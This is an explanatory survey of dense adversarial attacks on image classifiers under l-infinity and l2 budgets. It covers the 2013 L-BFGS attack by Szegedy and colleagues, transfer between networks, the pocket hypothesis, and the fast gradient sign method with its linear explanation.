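# Dense adversarial attacks under l-infinity and l2 limits, from 2013 to today

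## What an adversarial perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a picture of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in December 2013. Most work on new attacks since then concerns dense attacks, which change nearly every value in the image slightly, whereas sparse attacks change a few values, usually by a lot. The difference depends largely on how the size of a change is measured. Dense attacks usually use the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, or the l2 norm,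 which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

### Images, scores and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue intensity, for a total of 3,072 numbers per picture. Image files store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and the smallest step is 1/255, about 0.004. The picture is then one point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, inside a box whose sides run from 0 to 1.

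A classifier is a function that turns such a point into one score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The simplest classifier multiplies the 3,072 values by a table of weights and adds up the results for each class. A neural network chains many such steps, with a simple non-linear function between them. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

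Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of university course slides, gives an example in which a classifier scores a picture of a cat 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The exponentials of these scores are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier predicts "car". The loss measures this error as a single number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −log(0.13) = 2.04. It would be 0 if the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

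The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is again a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the picture. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. In the cat example, the loss rises by 0.87 per unit of car score and falls at the same rate per unit of cat score. The chain rule of calculus is then applied backward through the layers to turn these rates into a rate for each pixel value. The loss rises when we slightly brighten a value whose gradient is positive or slightly darken one whose gradient is negative.

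Training relies on the same calculus. As Mądry and colleagues set it out, training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it:

- training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ
- attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

Here y is the correct class, δ is the perturbation (the altered input minus the original) and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. Without Δ the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the pig image with a photograph of an airliner.

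### What the attacker wants and knows

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, call a perturbation δ successful when it lies in the allowed set Δ and the highest logit at x + δ belongs to a class other than the true class y. They add that Δ should be small enough for the true label to stay the same, but this depends on what people would see, and no formula guarantees it. A successful perturbation moves x across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Random noise seldom does this, so the direction has to be found by a search.

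A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one chosen wrong class t at x + δ, while an untargeted attack accepts any class other than y. Untargeted attacks are easier, sometimes because a minor error counts as success. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and that confusing these similar breeds is not a serious error. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

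Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers black-box attacks the most practical, and gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box ones. Its definition of white-box access also includes the training data, which most attacks on images don't need. Carlini and Wagner argue that their white-box assumption is realistic because an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the real target.

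### Four measures of size

Write δᵢ for the change to the i-th value. Four measures recur:

- l0 count: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i for which δᵢ ≠ 0
- l1 norm: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|
- l2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- l-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

For a toy image of four values and δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ sizes are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The last three are given by ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p grows without bound. The l0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. Papers also differ in what they count for l0. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as one change, while others count each colour value separately and get three.

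The budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. Under an l-infinity budget, each value can change by up to ε in either direction, regardless of how much the others change. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes such an attack as limited in how much it can change each pixel but able to change all of them by that amount. Leaving one value unchanged doesn't let the attacker change another by more, so the attack tends to change almost all of them. An l0 budget instead limits how many values can change but not by how much, so a chosen pixel can go from black to white.

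Under an l1 or l2 limit, the attacker can change one value more by changing others less. Suppose the attacker has 0.1 of total change to make. Putting it all on one value adds 0.01 to the sum of squares inside the l2 norm, while spreading it evenly over ten values adds only 0.001. An l2 limit therefore leaves room for many small changes. The l1 norm is 0.1 in both cases, so spreading the change doesn't make it smaller, and the attacker does best to put it where the loss is most sensitive. If the loss were a linear function of the input, the best l1 step would ideally change a single value, the best l2 step would be proportional to the gradient, and the best l-infinity step would change every value by the full ε.

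Attacks under an l1 limit tend to concentrate their changes, but they had little need to in recent tests. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the l1 budget and added a cap on the change to any one value, testing three l1 attacks on six pairings of dataset and ordinarily trained model. In all 18 settings, at least one cap of 32/255 or lower kept at least 95% of the attack's original success, and at the chosen caps the median peak change was about 80% smaller. The cap had to apply during the search. On CIFAR-10, one attack's success was 92% when it searched under the cap, but 4% when the cap was applied by clipping the finished perturbation.

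A perturbation can be spread out without being dense. In one ImageNet comparison at equal l1 size, the capped perturbations were as widely spread as an equal change to about 1,770 values, up from 215. The larger figure is around 1% of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. The l1 budget of 20 was too small to spread the change much further, because dividing it evenly over the whole picture would move each value by only about a thirtieth of one brightness step.

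In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p between 1 and 2, and set each budget so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Perturbations were generally sparser towards p = 1, but the two sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3. This was partly because the researchers had to use a different algorithm at exactly p = 1, and for most models it changed more pixels than the other algorithm did at p = 1.01. The shape of a perturbation therefore depends on the search method as well as the norm. It also depends on the model, since even attacks with p near 1 had to change a large fraction of the pixels to fool networks trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training).

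### Highest loss or smallest change

An attacker would like a confident mistake and a tiny perturbation, and the two pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of over 100 attack implementations, sort attacks by which of the two they hold fixed:

- fixed-budget: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- minimum-norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the prediction at x + δ differing from y

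Under both the l-infinity and l2 limits, every pixel value in the perturbed image x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly at that ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, which researchers often summarise by the median, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The distances also give robust accuracy at every budget. If four images have smallest l2 perturbations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, for example, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε, but it does not have to locate the boundary precisely, and it suits cases where the budget is already set.

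Both measurements can overstate a model's robustness, because the search may miss a perturbation that exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and the measured distance is an upper bound on the smallest distance. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it quickly in general.

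### Converting one budget into another

*RobustBench* uses fixed budgets for CIFAR-10 of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The l2 number is about 16 times the l-infinity number, but it allows less total change to the image. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity budget but produces an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

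Take a perturbation that moves every one of the 3,072 values by 8/255. Its l2 length is √3072 × 8/255, or about 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Going the other way, an l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by 0.5/√3072 = 0.009, about 2.3/255. But nothing obliges the attacker to spread it evenly. If n values share the budget equally, each moves by 0.5/√n:

| Values changed | Change to each | In steps of 1/255 | Sum of changes (l1) |
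|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 63.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 12.8 | 5.0 |
| 254 | 0.031 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3,072 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 27.7 |

The l2 budget allows the full l-infinity change on only 254 values, 8% of the picture, but it also allows a single value to move halfway across its range, which the l-infinity budget forbids, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. For any perturbation δ of an input with d values, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds grows with d.

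Researchers use the right-hand side of that rule when they can prove robustness only in l2 and want a statement about l-infinity. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10 a proof must reach an l2 radius of 0.4347 to cover an l-infinity limit of 2/255, and 1.739 to cover 8/255. These proofs are harder to obtain because an l2 ball of that radius also contains perturbations far outside the l-infinity limit, and the proof must cover those too. At 16/255 the converted proofs covered 10% of test images, the same as the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

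The factor √d makes the l2 ball just reach the corners of the l-infinity box, where every value has changed by the maximum allowed. Other conventions are defensible. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) argues that a fair comparison of norms should use regions of equal volume, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) does this with the approximation ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞. For CIFAR, it converts an l-infinity limit of 2/255 into an l2 radius of 36/255, which corresponds to d = 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting all 3,072 colour values instead gives about 63/255, and the corner rule gives 111/255. The largest of these three l2 radii for the same l-infinity limit is about three times the smallest.

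Image size matters as much as the convention. For ImageNet, *RobustBench* halves the l-infinity budget to 4/255, but changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by the full 4/255 gives a larger l2 length, 6.1, because the image has 49 times as many values as one from CIFAR-10. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, would move each value by a third of one brightness step, and saving the result as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away. Norms track visibility only roughly, and judging visibility from ε also requires knowing which norm is meant. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes l-infinity changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as perceptually similar to the original and changes of 32/255 as clearly perceptible. An l2 budget of 32/255 would allow only a faint change, 0.6/255 per value if spread evenly. Interpreting ε therefore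 requires both its norm and the number of input values.

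## The original attack of 2013 and the search for the smallest perturbation

A tiny change to the pixels of a dog picture doesn't change what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, therefore expected a network that classifies an image correctly to do the same for every image very close to it. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning by Biggio and Roli (2017), Szegedy's group wanted to see what networks had learned, not to break them, so they looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another. They expected it to alter the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

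### From a hard problem to an easier one

Write r for the perturbation, l for the chosen wrong class and f for the function that returns the predicted class. For an image x with m values, the problem is:

- minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]^m

This is a targeted, minimum-norm attack. The difficulty lies in the condition f(x + r) = l. A small step usually leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the condition gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that does have a slope:

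- minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r in [0, 1]^m

The loss measures error against the wrong class l, so the attacker wants it low. The constant c sets the weight given to distance relative to confidence in l.

For each c, they solved this with L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope, and it is slow where a function curves sharply in one direction and gently in another. Newton's method also uses the curvature, but it needs a table with one entry for every pair of input values. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) ran the same kind of attack on pictures with 146,523 values, for which the table would have about 21 billion entries. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from its last few steps, by comparing how far it moved with how much the gradient changed. Tabacof and Valle kept the last 15 steps, which took about 4.4 million numbers.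 The box-constrained version of L-BFGS keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 during the search.

The closest adversarial example comes from the largest c for which the attack still succeeds. Suppose that moving a distance r towards class l changes its lead over the correct class from −2 to −2 + 4r, so that the boundary lies at r = 0.5. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(2 − 4r)), and the attack minimises cr plus this loss. The minimum is at r = 1.42 for c = 0.1, at 0.77 for c = 1 and at 0.53 for c = 1.9. The attack fails for c = 3, where the minimum is at 0.23, and for c = 4, where it is at 0, because both fall short of the boundary.

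Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they searched for the minimum c. Taken literally, this would give a needlessly distant example, because c multiplies the norm. Wiyatno and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe raising c until the attack succeeds. Both descriptions would be right if the constant multiplied the loss instead, which is how Tabacof and Valle describe their constant. They start with a very small value, double it until the attack works, and then narrow down the value at which it begins to succeed.

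The penalty method would find the closest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS can settle in a dip that isn't the lowest and miss that example.

### What the attack found

Most of the measurements used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 grey values each. Szegedy and colleagues attacked three linear classifiers, two small networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units, and a classifier built on features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The linear classifiers differed in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. For each model they measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying it by √784 = 28 gives the l2 length.

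| Model | Normal test error | Root-mean-square distortion | l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

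Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the typical adversarial distortion, made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was still 51%. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a set of slides for a university reading group, gives the noise level as 0.1. That must be a mistake, because in the original tables noise of 0.1 barely changed any model's error.

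Photographs needed even smaller changes. On AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. AlexNet classified all the printed examples, which were chosen at random, as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, and they report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried.

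### The same images on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the smallest perturbation fools only the network it was made for, as it might if it depended on accidents of training. They gave each model's adversarial images to the other five. Images made for the larger sigmoid network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Both networks classified all the unaltered training images correctly.

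Images made for the linear model with medium weight decay did better, fooling the two sigmoid networks 35.9% and 27.3% of the time. Their distortion was larger (0.1), but random noise of that size caused no errors on either network, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Some of the other error rates are weaker evidence of transfer between models than they seem. For example, images made for the smaller sigmoid network gave a 21.1% error rate on the linear model with the strongest weight decay, but that model already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong.

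A second experiment also varied the training data. Networks A and B learned from one half of MNIST's 60,000 training images and had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. This time the researchers distorted test images, then repeated the test after scaling each perturbation up to a distortion of 0.1.

| Images distorted for | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
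|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks got about 2% of unaltered test images wrong. Adversarial examples therefore did transfer between the two halves of the data, weakly at the smallest distortion and much more strongly after lengthening. (Szegedy and colleagues put the increase in length at 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is about 67%.) It makes sense that longer perturbations transfer better, because a minimum-norm attack stops just past one network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. Later attacks on models with hidden weights rely on the same effect.

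### How much each layer can amplify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the weakness in the network's weights. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the l2 distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, the constant is at most the matrix's largest singular value. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network.

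For AlexNet's eight layers with weights, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000, a bound so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The researchers pointed out that a small bound would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but a large one does not imply that any do. An objection in the reading-group slides is that a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, whereas adversarial examples depend on behaviour near particular images. The analysis did suggest penalising large bounds during training as a defence.

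Szegedy et al. (2013) also tried training on adversarial examples as a remedy, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. The error fell only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images. These errors were measured on ordinary test images, so they do not show whether the network became more robust to attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later described the approach as impractical at the time because it required a compute-intensive constrained optimisation inside the training loop.

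### Are adversarial examples in isolated pockets?

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network can do well on new images and still have errors very close to almost all of them. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number picked at random is almost never rational. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that sorts positive from negative numbers correctly if they are irrational and wrongly if they are rational. It would make no errors on random test numbers, yet there would be an error arbitrarily close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training would produce such a rule,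 which the analogy does not explain.

The 2013 data already count against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. A linear classifier has flat boundaries and cannot contain pockets, yet the one with weak weight decay failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the sigmoid networks. Perturbations lengthened by about two-thirds in the same direction still fooled the network they were made for every time, whereas they would have passed out of a small pocket. Pockets also make transfer hard to explain, since networks trained on different images would have to develop them in the same places.

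The weak effect of random noise can also be explained without pockets. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a flat boundary at distance D from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 in a CIFAR-10 image, but it rarely crosses the boundary because almost all of it points in directions that don't lead there. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives the general rule that, when boundaries are nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

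The MNIST figures roughly fit this picture. If the 49% error rate under noise with σ = 1 were split evenly among the nine wrong digits, each would account for about 5.4 percentage points. The formula then puts each boundary about 1.6 away, close to the 1.6 and 1.8 measured for the sigmoid networks. This is a rough check, since it treats all images as alike.

Ford and colleagues found that, for most images on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they tested, the distance to the nearest error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. They also used the theorem that, for a given error rate under Gaussian noise, the typical noisy image is furthest from an error when all the errors lie on one side of a flat plane. Scattering the same errors into fine pockets would bring them closer, but the measured distances were near the theorem's maximum. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result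 for a toy dataset, where even a small error rate forces errors to lie near typical points, whatever the model. Ford and colleagues' measurements show that the adversarial examples people find can be explained without fine pockets. They don't prove that there are none, because a search that follows gradients could miss very fine ones.

Tabacof and Valle tested these regions by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 random draws per image at each noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation to push images completely out of the adversarial region, though these regions were less stable than those around the unaltered images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 images for up to 50 adversarial directions, each perpendicular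 to all the others. They then sampled random combinations of these directions and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated. However, they counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range, and for the ordinarily trained network as few as 40% of the sampled directions gave such a point.

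Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, go further and argue that the wrong classes fill most of the space. They generated images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a given class with over 90% confidence, and estimated that these spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with only 10 to 20 for natural images of a class. On this view, every image is close to every class. The estimate may be somewhat inflated, because each generated image started as random noise, which spreads across every dimension. A second estimate gave a lower bound of about 500, still far above the figure for natural images.

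The 2013 suggestion was right that these errors are "low-probability", since natural images and random noise rarely produce them, but wrong that they lie in "pockets".

### Earlier attacks and the question of priority

Others had fooled classifiers on purpose before Szegedy and colleagues did. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. The attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, to keep the message readable.

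*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues), first published in 2013 and posted online in 2017, is the closest predecessor. Its fixed-budget attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score and, whenever a step takes the input beyond a maximum distance from the original, moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. An optional term pulls the input towards known examples of the class it is meant to imitate.

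Biggio and colleagues used the attack to turn a handwritten 3 into a "7" under an l1 limit. The classifier in this 2013 experiment was linear, although Biggio and Roli later described the digit examples as attacks on nonlinear models. The main test was on malicious PDF files, which the attacker could change only by adding keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only a substitute model trained on 100 files, an early case of transfer. Neural networks at first looked much harder to fool because their scores were almost flat and gave the attack no gradient to follow. The extra term helped the attack make progress in these flat regions.

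Gradient-based attacks, distance limits and substitute models all arguably predate the December 2013 paper. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small to notice could fool deep networks on ordinary photographs, and gave evidence that such changes transfer between architectures and between separate training sets. Their focus on the smallest change also shaped many people's definition of adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli consider that a misconception where security is concerned, because an attacker who can change an input by a certain amount has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary, and will use the whole allowance to make the mistake as confident as possible.

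## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can use any adversarial example within that budget, not just the closest one. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only a single gradient calculation, usually finds one with far less computation than the L-BFGS search. They also took its success as support for their argument that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, an explanation that has held up less well than the method.

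### The best step against a linear function

Suppose that the loss near an image is linear, so that a perturbation δ raises it by g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient. The best perturbation of size ε then depends on the norm:

- l-infinity: no value can change by more than ε, so no term in the sum can exceed ε|gᵢ|. Setting δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) reaches this maximum in every term at once, for a total gain of ε‖g‖₁.
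- l2: g·δ is the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points along g, so δ = εg/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.
- l1: each unit of change gains most on the value with the largest |gᵢ|. The attacker puts all of ε there and gains ε‖g‖∞.

For a toy image of four values with g = (4, −2, 1, 1), this gives:

| Limit | Best perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
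| l-infinity | ε × (1, −1, 1, 1) | 8ε |
| l2 | ε × (0.85, −0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | 4.69ε |
| l1 | ε × (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4ε |

The gains can't be used to rank the three attacks, because ε isn't comparable across norms, but the attacks do differ in which values they change. Under the l-infinity and l2 limits, the attacks are dense because they change every value whose gradient isn't exactly zero. The l-infinity step changes the first and last values equally, although the loss is four times as sensitive to the first. The l1 step is sparse because it changes only the value with the largest gradient. In a real image, that value can't change further once it reaches 0 or 1, so the rest of the budget goes to the value with the next largest gradient.

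### One gradient step in a neural network

FGSM applies the l-infinity step to the loss of a neural network:

- δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, the perturbation is the most damaging only under a linear approximation of the loss.

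Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results on test images. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

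The large MNIST budget lets every pixel move by up to 64 of the 255 brightness steps, for an l2 length of up to 7, whereas L-BFGS needed less than 2 on the small sigmoid networks of 2013. The researchers argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with today's usual 8/255. On ImageNet, a smaller step of 0.007, equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling, changed how the GoogLeNet network classified a photograph.

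### Do small changes add up in high dimensions?

The linear explanation starts from the fact that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of its range. A classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation that stays below that in every pixel, but a linear classifier can't, because it adds up the effects of all the pixel changes. If it has n weights of average magnitude m, the best l-infinity perturbation of size ε changes its score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed.

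Suppose a linear model has 3,072 weights of size 0.05, and an attacker can change each input value by up to 8/255. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0016, but together they can move it by 4.8. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.09.

Limited pixel precision is a weak starting point for the argument, since the main MNIST results used changes 64 times larger than the smallest storable step. Tanay and Griffin also call the l-infinity norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because it ignores how many pixels change.

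Their main objection is that higher dimension does not make the perturbation's effect larger relative to the score of the unaltered image. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes, both grow in proportion to n. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, adding a little noise and training a linear classifier on the 3s and 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. The root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.16 and 0.155, although the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

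They also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the entire right half grey, and a person would also place the result midway between the classes. So a linear function of many inputs has adversarial examples only if it puts weight on things that people don't notice.

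Enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any new detail, so the MNIST test may understate the effect of dimension. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank detailed images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each on one image size, and found that the distortion at which 90% of attacks succeeded generally fell as the images got larger. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the root-mean-square distortion fell from 2.2 to 1.1 brightness steps for one network that denoised its input, and from 6.6 to 1.2 for one with adversarial training.

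Tanay and Griffin's argument would predict no fall in the change per pixel. If the l2 distance to the boundary had stayed fixed, the change per pixel would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. For these two networks, it fell by factors of about 2 and 5.5. Dimension does seem to matter for real images, though not in the simple way that εmn implies.

Several theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, but they assume that each class spreads its probability fairly evenly over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class of images occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. With their estimates, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or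 from the design of the networks.

### How nearly linear are networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. When they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the logits rose and fell in straight segments, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner later saw that logits also change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example.

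"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a highly non-linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored template. FGSM still caused 55.4% errors on MNIST, but the model's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Deeper RBF networks might have combined low confidence on adversarial inputs with accuracy, but the researchers could not get them to fit the training data.

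More recent measurements suggest that modern networks are linear only over very short distances. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, studied seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They changed each picture's pixels by increasing amounts in a fixed direction and compared the change in the features with the change the gradient predicts. In random directions, the prediction was typically off by more than 10% once the pixels had changed by 0.05 to 0.31 of a brightness step, depending on the encoder. The prediction failed sooner in the most sensitive direction. At about one brightness step, the features had typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted.

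FGSM needs much less than this, since it uses only the signs of the gradient. The same researchers tested a gradient-sign step in ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data. The step moved the score in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, though typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. ODIN changes each pixel by only about a third of a brightness step, so this result doesn't show that the direction is still good at 8/255. The high error rates under FGSM are better evidence for that. Together, I think these results suggest that the gradient at the image remains useful for choosing a direction for some distance after it stops accurately predicting the size of the change. This is a weaker claim than the original one of linearity.

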